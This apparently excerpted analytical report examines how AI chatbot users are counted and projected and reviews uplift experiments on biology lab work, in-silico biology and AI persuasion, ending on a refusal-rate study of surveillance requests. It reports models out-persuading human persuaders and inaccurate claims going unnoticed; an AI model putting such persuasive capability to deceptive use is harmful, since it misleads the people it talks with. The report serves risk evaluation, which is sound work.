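OpenAI announced 1 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Mediasat. The weekly count was still approaching that level, as PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reported. On 6 August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) referred to "more than 1 billion people" without naming a period. The audience did not necessarily grow by a fifth between June's 1 billion and December's 1.2 billion, because the first figure is monthly and the second weekly.

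If the June figure and February's 900 million weekly users counted the same things, and the weekly count did not fall in between, at least nine in ten monthly users were also using ChatGPT in a given week. That high share is more believable because Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use from outside, estimated that the average ChatGPT user opened the app on more than 12 days a month, according to Mezha's *OpenAI*, a Ukrainian news report from 2025. That average could still include many people who opened the app only once or twice a month.

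### Web traffic, downloads and surveys

Outside measures provide some check on what companies report, although each captures only part of the use. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how far two measures can diverge. ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users grew about 3 times over a similar period.

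If both numbers are right, web traffic per weekly user roughly halved. Epoch AI thinks it is more likely that users moved from the website to the app than that they lost interest or that OpenAI's count had become inflated. The traffic figures come from SimilarWeb, which measures website visits but not app use. The ChatGPT app had 1.9 billion downloads between October 2024 and September 2025, more than any other app that year. Mezha also reports Sensor Tower's estimate that users spent 16 minutes a day in the app in the first half of 2025, which suggests that many of those downloads led to regular use.

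Downloads, by contrast, overstate the number of new users. OpenAI announced 250 million weekly users in October 2024 and 800 million a year later, an increase of 550 million. There were about three and a half downloads for every additional weekly user. Some people will have replaced a phone or also installed the app on a tablet, while others already used the website or tried the app once and left.

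Comparisons between services work better when they use the same measure and period. Epoch AI reports that Gemini's monthly active users grew about 30 per cent between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's grew 5 per cent. Gemini was growing faster, but from a smaller base.

Surveys count people rather than accounts, so someone with several accounts is counted once. They can also include people who use AI through an employer's plan or inside another product, as long as those people realise they are using it. Epoch AI polled US adults with the polling firm Blue Rose Research in late 2025. About 35 per cent of registered voters said they had used ChatGPT in the past week, and 24 per cent said the same of Gemini.

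Meta AI came far behind both in the poll, which is surprising given Meta's claim of a billion monthly users. Epoch AI points out that Meta has built the assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, so some of the billion may be people who triggered it once by accident. In a monthly count, one accidental tap is enough to make someone a user for the whole month. But the poll covered only the United States, and Meta is strongest in countries where WhatsApp dominates. The poll gives reason to doubt that a billion people chose to use Meta AI, but it cannot show how many did.

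A US poll is also a limited check on ChatGPT's global user count. According to Epoch AI, India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States by the end of 2025, so most of the growth reported in a global count could occur without changing the poll's results.

The wording of a question also makes a large difference. In the Epoch AI poll, 59.8 per cent of men and 54.4 per cent of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. When Blue Rose asked in November 2025 how often people used AI tools, 38.9 per cent said once or twice a week or more. Some of the difference may come from people who used a tool that week but don't do so regularly. Others may recall more use when asked about named services. Chatterji and colleagues also expect some bias when people report their own use. The gap of nearly 20 points suggests that survey percentages need wide margins.

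The research firm EMARKETER expected 30 per cent of US internet users to use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8 per cent to use Gemini and 5.4 per cent to use Claude (*Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*). These are analysts' estimates for internet users, whereas Epoch AI's figures come from a survey of registered voters, so EMARKETER's slightly lower percentages do not show a decline. Both sources rank ChatGPT first and Gemini second in the United States.

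Surveys also show that counts based on plan type misclassify some workplace use. In the Epoch AI poll, 36 per cent of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18 per cent said their job provided access to a chatbot. Many were evidently using personal accounts. A count that excludes business plans therefore omits some workers but still includes those who use personal accounts for work.

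### People behind an API key

None of these measures counts the people who reach a model through the API or a downstream product. In December 2024, OpenAI said that 1.3 million developers in the United States had built on its technology (PYMNTS, 2024). That figure doesn't show how many people use what the developers built, since one developer might have written a script for herself and another might run an app with ten million users.

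Traffic volume is not much help in counting users either. The API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in 2025. At an average of 1,000 tokens per person, that would mean 8.6 billion people, more than the population of the world. If all the traffic came from software agents using 10 million tokens a day each, there would be about 860,000 agents. Both rates are hypothetical, but real use includes both short questions and long automated jobs, and the mix cannot be worked out from the total. In that total, the letting agency's script for 8,000 contracts looks much like 8,000 tenants asking once each.

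A user count can miss much of a developer's business, as Anthropic's finances show. The company filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of that year, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, and many customers pay by the token, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Billing by the token does not require counting the people behind the requests.

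Revenue is also concentrated in a small number of accounts. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers brought in 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026, while the 40 million smaller ones brought in the rest. A large account might belong to a bank whose staff use Claude, or to a software company that passes millions of people's requests to Claude.

A full count would need the companies that run downstream products to share their user lists, because adding up their published totals would count some people more than once. Our tenant might use ChatGPT at home, the contract button on a property website and an insurer's AI support line in the same week, and the total would count her three times. To remove the duplicates, somebody would have to match customer records across competing businesses, which raises privacy problems. OpenAI can recognise some of these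 people, but only if they choose to sign in with a ChatGPT account.

Misuse rates depend on whether they are calculated per account or per person. Suppose a developer has a million API accounts and closes 500 of them in a year for fraud, or one account in 2,000. If the accounts together serve 300 million people, and each closed account belonged to one fraudster, the rate per person is one in 600,000. Someone could use the same 500 closures to argue that API customers are unusually dangerous or that hardly anyone abuses the API, depending on which rate they cite.

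Consumer apps have a milder version of the problem. Suppose OpenAI banned 12,000 ChatGPT accounts for fraud over a year. Dividing by 1.2 billion weekly users gives one in 100,000, but more people use ChatGPT over a year than in any one week, so the denominator is too small. The numerator probably overcounts people, since one group of fraudsters may hold hundreds of accounts. Both errors make fraudsters look more common than they are. Leaving out fraud that OpenAI never noticed has the opposite effect, and the user count can't be used to estimate how much was missed.

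Downstream products make both the numerator and the denominator less certain. If a fraudster uses the property website's contract button, the developer may not detect him among the site's other visitors. If the developer does detect him, it can ask the website to find and remove him, or it can revoke the website's API key and cut off every tenant using the site.

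## Projections of user growth and their record

Developers need estimates of future users as well as counts of past ones, because they order computing capacity years ahead and have to expand their monitoring before new users arrive. Investors want the same estimates to help them value the companies.

A projection is an estimate of a future value, while a target is a value an organisation aims for. OpenAI reportedly had a target of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and reportedly projects 2.6 billion by 2030. A missed target is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because a company may deliberately set a target it has only an even chance of meeting.

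Analysts can project user growth by extending a recent trend, fitting a curve that levels off at a ceiling, multiplying a population by the share assumed to become users, or working back from a business plan. ChatGPT's published user figures are frequent enough to test the first two methods.

### Extending a trend

The simplest projection takes two recent figures and assumes that growth continues in the same way. A linear projection adds the same number of users every day, and an exponential one multiplies the total by the same factor every day:

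Linear: N(t) = N₀ + bt

Exponential: N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt)

Here N₀ is the latest count, t is the number of days since then, b is the number of users added per day, g is the daily growth rate, and e is about 2.718.

OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. On 4 August, OpenAI's Nick Turley posted that ChatGPT was on track to reach 700 million that week, TechRepublic reported. That is a gain of 200 million in 126 days, or about 1.59 million a day. If the count kept rising by that amount each day, it would reach 700 + 149 × 1.59, or about 937 million, by 31 December, 149 days later. If it instead kept growing by a factor of 1.4 every 126 days, it would reach 700 × 1.4^(149/126), or about 1,042 million. OpenAI's target of 1 billion lay between the two projections.

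The straight-line projection was very accurate for two months. It gives 800 million for early October, the figure Sam Altman announced at OpenAI's developer conference, while the exponential gives about 830 million. Then growth slowed. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the count at more than 900 million on 27 February 2026. For that date, the straight line gives 1.03 billion and the exponential 1.22 billion.

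OpenAI did not publish a count for 31 December. If growth was even between October and February, ChatGPT ended the year with about 860 million weekly users. On that estimate, the straight-line projection was 9 per cent too high and the exponential projection 21 per cent too high. PYMNTS, relaying a report by the technology news site The Information, attributes the slowdown to a backlash against the GPT-5 model and stronger competition. Nobody could have predicted either factor from two user counts in March and August.

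The starting figures affect a projection even more than the type of curve. IT之家 lists 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 200 million in August 2024. Extending that trend to the end of 2025 gives roughly 400 million with a straight line and 600 to 700 million with an exponential, both far too low. The same list has 300 million in December 2024 and 500 million at the end of March 2025. From those figures, a straight line gives about 950 million and an exponential about 1.6 billion. These projections all cover one service and one date.

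A single misdated figure can also make growth appear to slow or hide a real slowdown. In December 2025, Epoch AI put ChatGPT at nearly 800 million weekly users by August, although Turley's post gave 700 million. Growth had stopped by October if the August figure was 800 million, but had not slowed at all if it was 700 million. Epoch AI thought growth might have slowed slightly but warned that it was too soon to tell.

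### The record in 2026

In February 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 per cent a month, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT Growing Faster Than 10% Per Month* (2026). Reuters was relaying CNBC's account of an internal message and could not verify it. Growth of 10 per cent a month from 900 million users at the end of February would have produced about 1.5 billion by 6 August. OpenAI announced that day that ChatGPT had reached 1 billion, Asianet Newsable reported, which means average growth since the end of February had been about 2 per cent a month.

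Altman may have been right about the month he was describing, but growth of 10 per cent a month more than triples a user base in a year. At that rate, ChatGPT would have passed OpenAI's projection for 2030 by February 2027.

An analyst who had learned from this to expect slow growth would have projected too few users in August. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in the 160 days since the February announcement, or about 19 million a month. At that pace, linear and exponential extrapolation both give about 1.03 billion users by 29 September. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion on that date, so the projection was 14 per cent too low after 54 days. If both figures count the same products, a team that had sized its monitoring for 1.03 billion people had 16 per cent more users than it had planned for.

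OpenAI had lifted the limit on free text chats in the meantime. Nobody has published evidence of how many users this brought in, but such changes are hard for outside forecasters to anticipate, because the developer sets the prices and limits that affect growth and knows about changes to them before anyone else.

On 2 November, Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months, a period that began around 3 September. But OpenAI had already cited 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Taken literally, Fry's dates would mean that ChatGPT gained all 200 million users in 26 days and then none for five weeks.

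Fry's two months more plausibly ran from the end of July to the end of September. The Information reported that ChatGPT was already close to 1 billion weekly users at the end of July, so both the total and the duration fit. The growth would then be real, but already a month old when Fry called it recent. Or the September figure may have covered all of OpenAI's products, and ChatGPT alone may not have reached 1.2 billion until November. Both explanations are consistent with the dates.

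### Curves with a ceiling

Straight lines and exponentials eventually pass the number of people on Earth. An S-curve avoids this by starting almost exponentially, then slowing and levelling off. The most common version is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the largest number of users the service will ever have. The midpoint m is the date when it reaches half that number, and g is the growth rate at the start, when the service has hardly any users. Later, when the service has N users, the growth rate is g × (1 − N/K). It is therefore 90 per cent of g at a tenth of the ceiling and 50 per cent of g at half the ceiling.

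The Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969, adds an account of why people start using a product:

dN/dt = (α + β × N/K) × (K − N)

The left side is the number of new users in a short period. On the right, K − N is the number of eventual users who have not yet started. Each of these people has a chance α of starting for reasons unrelated to other users, such as an advertisement, and a further chance β × N/K that depends on how many people already use the product. Textbooks usually write p and q for α and β, and call them the coefficients of innovation and imitation. If α is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve.

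Suppose a hypothetical service has 1 billion users and a ceiling of 3 billion, with α at 0.01 a year and β at 0.4. At the current pace, each of the 2 billion people yet to join has a chance of 0.01 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 14 per cent, of joining within a year. That is roughly 290 million new users a year, nearly all of whom join because of existing users' influence.

Bass wanted to forecast first purchases of durable goods. A household that has bought its first freezer stays in the count of buyers, but a chatbot's weekly users can stop using it. Both formulas can only rise towards the ceiling, so they cannot represent a fall in weekly users.

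A more serious problem is that early data provide very little information about the ceiling, because a curve with a high ceiling and a late midpoint looks almost the same at first as one with a lower ceiling and an earlier midpoint. The table shows four logistic curves that pass exactly through ChatGPT's 500 million users at the end of March 2025 and 700 million on 4 August.

| Assumed ceiling | End of 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
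|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.86 billion | 0.90 billion | 0.98 billion |
| 1.5 billion | 0.94 billion | 1.03 billion | 1.28 billion |
| 3 billion | 1.00 billion | 1.13 billion | 1.66 billion |
| 6 billion | 1.02 billion | 1.18 billion | 1.89 billion |
| OpenAI's figure | None published | More than 0.9 billion | 1.2 billion |

Raising the ceiling from 3 billion to 6 billion users changes the projection for the end of 2025 by only about 20 million. OpenAI usually announces user counts in round hundreds of millions, which is too coarse to distinguish the two curves.

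By September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, although a curve with a ceiling of 1 billion had fitted the data almost perfectly in February. An analyst could reasonably have concluded from that fit that the service was close to saturation.

User growth may not have a single ceiling. Epoch AI noted that 30 per cent of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025, and it expected slower growth there than in the rest of the world. Daily users in India had grown sevenfold over the preceding year. A global curve combines countries at very different stages of adoption, and a new free offer or a new kind of product can raise the ceiling in all of them.

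### Multiplying a population by a share

Forecasters can also estimate future users, or choose a ceiling for an S-curve, by multiplying the number of people who could use a service by the share they expect to use it. Suppose a service can reach 5 billion adults, 75 per cent of whom are online. If 30 per cent of those online use it every week, the share Epoch AI gives for rich countries in 2025, it has about 1.1 billion users. At 60 per cent it has 2.25 billion, and at 80 per cent it has 3 billion. Statisticians can estimate the number of adults and internet connections fairly well, but the result depends mostly on the share who will use the service, which is a guess about future behaviour.

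The British bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would have 3 billion users by 2030. Fudzilla's *OpenAI is digging a deeper money pit than anyone guessed* (2025) reports that HSBC's analysts modelled user growth as an S-curve, starting from about 800 million in October 2025, and described the result as 44 per cent of the world's adults outside China. Lichtenberg's *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (2025) gives 44 per cent of the world's adults, without excluding China.

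Neither description matches the numbers. If 3 billion people are 44 per cent of a group, the group contains about 6.8 billion people, which is more than all the adults in the world and close to the number of people of all ages who live outside China. HSBC may have divided by the whole population, or somebody may have mislabelled the percentage. The estimate of 3 billion is safer to use than the percentage.

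HSBC used its estimate of user numbers to estimate OpenAI's revenue. It calculated that every additional 500 million users would add about $36 billion to cumulative revenue by 2030, while raising the share who pay from 10 to 20 per cent would add $194 billion. The user estimate could therefore be wrong by hundreds of millions without changing the bank's main conclusion that OpenAI would need at least $207 billion of further funding.

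### Working back from a business plan

A company can also start with the revenue it needs and calculate how many users would produce it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing a source familiar with investor presentations, reported that OpenAI expected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's products would reach 2.75 billion weekly users. The $100 billion works out to about $36 per user a year. If advertisers paid only $30 per user, OpenAI would need about 3.3 billion users to earn the same.

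OpenAI's other reported projection is for ChatGPT subscriptions. According to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025), the company expected ChatGPT to have 2.6 billion weekly users by 2030, of whom 8.5 per cent, or about 220 million, would pay. The 2.75 billion figure is for OpenAI's products in general, so the higher number does not necessarily mean that the company became more optimistic.

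Neither Axios nor Reuters reported how OpenAI arrived at its projected user numbers. The company may have estimated users first and calculated revenue from that estimate, or it may have chosen a user number that made its plan work. Only the first approach would provide evidence about future use, and the strength of that evidence would depend on how OpenAI made the estimate.

### What 2.6 billion users would take

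ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026. To reach the projected 2.6 billion by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 29 million a month for 49 months. Meeting the advertising forecast would take about 32 million a month if ChatGPT accounts for all of it, and meeting HSBC's estimate would take about 37 million. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, reaching even 2.6 billion would take 38 million a month.

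The required growth of 29 million users a month is plausible. ChatGPT grew from 800 million users in early October 2025 to 1.2 billion in early December 2026, also about 29 million a month, which put it on a straight-line path to OpenAI's projection. But half of the gain came in August and September 2026, and growth at other times was often well below the average.

Other curves through the same two figures give very different totals for the end of 2030. Logistic curves give 1.5 billion users with a ceiling of 1.5 billion, 2.55 billion with a ceiling of 3 billion, and about 3.5 billion with a ceiling of 6 billion. Exponential growth with no ceiling gives 5 billion, which would be most of the world's adults. The straight-line projection also depends on the date attached to the latest figure. If ChatGPT already had 1.2 billion users on 29 September and the line starts from there, it reaches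 2.9 billion instead of 2.6 billion.

There is now one payer for every twelve weekly users, or about 8.3 per cent, close to the 8.5 per cent projected for 2030, four years away. The two shares may not be comparable, because the current one includes business seats. The projection reportedly started from about 35 million people on the Plus and Pro plans in July 2025, or 5 per cent of weekly users at the time. Reuters did not specify whether the 220 million for 2030 would include business seats or cheaper plans.

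In February 2026, consumer subscribers were about 5.6 per cent of weekly users, and adding business users raises the paying share to about 6.6 per cent. If business seats had doubled to 18 million by December, about 82 million consumers would be paying, or 6.8 per cent of weekly users. The paying share has probably risen since 2025 on any definition, but it isn't clear that it has come close to the projection.

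### Incentives and unnamed sources

OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users and $110 billion of new investment in the same post. Axios described the advertising forecast as part of an effort to convince investors, including potential backers of a future public share sale, that OpenAI had several growing sources of revenue. A company seeking investment has a reason to prefer high projections and to publish new user figures when they are good. The gaps between announcements may be periods of slow growth, or the company may have had no occasion to publish figures.

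OpenAI's spending plans add to the pressure to project fast growth, since they would be hard to defend alongside a projection of modest growth. The company planned to spend as much as $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* put OpenAI's revenue at about $25 billion a year and its target for 2030 at $280 billion.

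An incentive is a reason to check a number but does not show that it is wrong. OpenAI's reported figures of 2.6 billion and 2.75 billion users are both lower than HSBC's estimate of 3 billion. HSBC used its estimate in an analysis that was unflattering to OpenAI, and a lower user count would have made the funding shortfall look worse.

On 27 April 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had failed to reach 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) noted that the Journal's sources were unidentified people familiar with the matter. Many outlets repeated the story, but that does not corroborate it. The Information likewise attributed the 2.6 billion projection to one unnamed person, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

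In a statement to Reuters, quoted in *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*, Altman and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, called the *Journal*'s report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned" on buying as much computing capacity as they could. The statement responded to a claim that Friar had worried about paying for future computing contracts, but it did not address the user target. A spokesperson also called the report "prime clickbait" and said the business was strong. The Next Web observed that these replies did not rebut the specific claims. That criticism is fair, since OpenAI could have denied that it had such a user target or published its user count for December.

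Later evidence supports the *Journal*. In July, *The Information* reported, based on information OpenAI had shared internally, that ChatGPT was approaching 1 billion weekly users seven months after OpenAI had hoped to reach that number. The evidence for the target still comes from reporting from inside the company, but OpenAI's own announcements of 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and just over 900 million in February 2026 make it very unlikely that ChatGPT reached 1 billion in December.

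The date on which OpenAI reached 1 billion users is open to dispute. Before the August announcement, OpenAI had already said that its models reached more than 1 billion active users, according to CTV News. TechSpot guessed that this was a weekly figure, while Asianet Newsable treated it as a wider total that included other companies' products. A forecast of the date could therefore be counted as correct if it matched either announcement.

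### What a reliable projection would publish

A projection that others can check needs a definition of a user, including the period, the products covered and how logged-out visitors are counted. It also needs a publication date and the past counts behind it, with exact dates and less rounding than OpenAI uses now. The forecaster should state the formula and, for an S-curve, explain the choice of ceiling and show the results for other ceilings. The forecaster should also state any assumptions about prices and free usage limits, because a change in either can make the projection obsolete within weeks.

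A projection of user growth should give a range with a probability attached. In the worked examples, straight-line projections were about 9 per cent too high after five months, 14 per cent too high after seven, and 14 per cent too low after less than two. A range much narrower than 15 per cent either way would be hard to defend, even for the next six months. The range for 2030 would have to be much wider, which a single figure such as 2.6 billion does not show.

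An invented forecast could read: "We give an 80 per cent chance that between 1.15 and 1.6 billion logged-in accounts will send ChatGPT a message in the last week of June 2027, if free text chats remain unlimited." OpenAI could publish the actual count in July. After a dozen such forecasts, readers could check whether about 80 per cent of the counts fell within the stated ranges.

To plan against misuse, the developer would also have to project how much each account can do. If the number of ChatGPT users grows by 10 per cent in a year while the average user's agent sends ten times as many requests, the developer has 11 times as much traffic to monitor, but a projection of weekly users would show only the 10 per cent growth.

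## Experiments on whether access makes harm easier

The formula for expected harm multiplies the number of users by u, the amount that access adds to an attempt's chance of success. If u is zero for some crime, having more users doesn't increase the expected harm from it. Researchers can test what a model knows with automated question sets, or ask specialists to probe it for dangerous help, but neither method shows what an ordinary person could do with the answers. Uplift trials show this by measuring how well people perform with a model's help. People increasingly cite these trials in decisions about releasing models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

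### How an uplift experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners with a difficult laboratory task. She recruits 200 beginners and randomly assigns half to use the chatbot and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. If participants could choose their group, the more skilled or determined ones might pick the chatbot, and she could mistake their advantage for the chatbot's effect.

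She also registers her main outcome before the trial starts, so that she can't later pick one that differed between the groups by luck. If the chatbot has no effect and she tests twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance that at least one crosses it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The people who score the results should not know which group each result came from.

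The result depends on the comparison group. Suppose 10 per cent of beginners would succeed with no help, 30 per cent with the internet, and 33 per cent with the internet and the chatbot. The chatbot's uplift over the internet alone is then 3 percentage points. A researcher who compared the last group with beginners who had no help would report an uplift of 23 points, 20 of which came from the internet.

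A developer can also compare its model with another AI model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, to find out what releasing Beam would add to the risk. A trial like this could find no difference even if both models helped a great deal. Reflection did not test the plans in a laboratory, and it describes the study as not statistically significant.

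### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. (LLMs, or large language models, are the type of model behind ChatGPT.) Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and used a common laboratory virus in place of a dangerous one.

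An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the internet-only group. Before being assigned to a group, all participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. Nobody taught them the biology or told them which materials to use, and the inventory included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

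The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with model access completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with model access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be.

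The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The group with models did better on most of the other measurements. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55 per cent of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable, because excluding people who dropped out can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22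 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

To make more use of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42. If the assumptions of their analysis hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval). The interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit, but it comes from a separate calculation of a different quantity. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

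If 20 per cent of people complete a task with the internet alone, the interval implies that between 15 and 52 per cent would complete it with a model, with a central estimate of 28 per cent. The result is therefore consistent with the model hindering people or helping them a great deal. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold effect for these novices, tasks and models, but it does not show that the effect was zero.

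Success in the trial also does not show that a participant could cause harm, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement, but it accounts for the obstacles outside the laboratory.

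### Why later models may differ

The result surprised people because models had done so well on written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Models also help novices far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This trial was less strict than the laboratory one because ten participants alternated between the two conditions instead of being randomly assigned to one.

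Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores on a virology test of 22 per cent for experts, 28 per cent for novices with models and 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models on their own. Many of the novices would have scored higher by copying a good model's answers.

One explanation for the gap between the two trials is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

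The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, an American think tank, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They examined the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing any work by hand.

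Lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it appeared from the original count, in which 56 people with models had requested the right materials and 12 of them, or 21 per cent, completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent. Manual skill still mattered, because the other 17 failed.

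Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, although novices might still not follow the better advice correctly. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The physical laboratory trials before Hong and colleagues' had only eight and ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Reflection says it is in the early stages of running its own physical laboratory trial.

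Nobody has completed one yet, and the estimate of 1.42 describes models that are more than a year old, so it may understate what current models could do for a novice. But Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, so their participants may have received help that a member of the public would not.

### Persuading people by text

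Fraud and political manipulation don't require a laboratory, and a model can do much of the work itself. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants to test how well models persuade people. They first posted the results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

In the first three experiments, people discussed a British policy question by online text chat with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

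The models moved people's views by about 13 points more than the control chat did. The human persuaders had cash prizes to compete for, and all but the random members of the public had time to prepare or practise, but each group did worse than the models:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
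| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They also limited some of the models to a debater's speed and length. The normal models still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the limited models tied with them.

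The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to a model or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The model's lead of about 15 pence is much more certain, with an interval from 11 to 18 pence.

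Unlike the biology trials, these experiments compare a model with a human persuader. They therefore show whether a criminal group could replace its staff with software, but not whether a fraudster does better with a model than with a search engine. For an unskilled fraudster who hands his conversations to a model, the model's 8.2-point lead over random members of the public is probably the most relevant figure. A group that no longer needs a person for each conversation could also hold many more conversations, so a model could increase the number of attempts as well as the chance that each succeeds.

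Fraud differs from the charity experiment in ways that could matter a lot. The participants had signed up for a paid study, the cause was genuine, and they were donating pennies the researchers had just given them. A fraudster has to get a stranger to reply, win their trust under a false identity and persuade them to hand over their own savings. The experiment is reasonable evidence that models can ask for money persuasively, but it doesn't measure how often scams would succeed.

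The implications for politics are more direct because the participants discussed real policies. They were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate statements in a conversation barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had lied. A campaign willing to mislead would have lost little persuasive power by doing so.

However, the effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Nobody measured how fast the effects faded in the first weeks, which matters for a campaign that reaches voters just before an election. A campaign would also have to get people to chat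 about policy for a quarter of an hour without being paid. The researchers did not test spoken conversation, repeated contact or high-stakes decisions.

### Willingness to answer

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model's help. A simpler test is to send a model harmful requests and count how many it answers. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, did this with requests for surveillance help, including tracking individuals, designing camera networks and inferring private facts about people. Hussain used ChatGPT's public web page without logging in, between March and May 2026.

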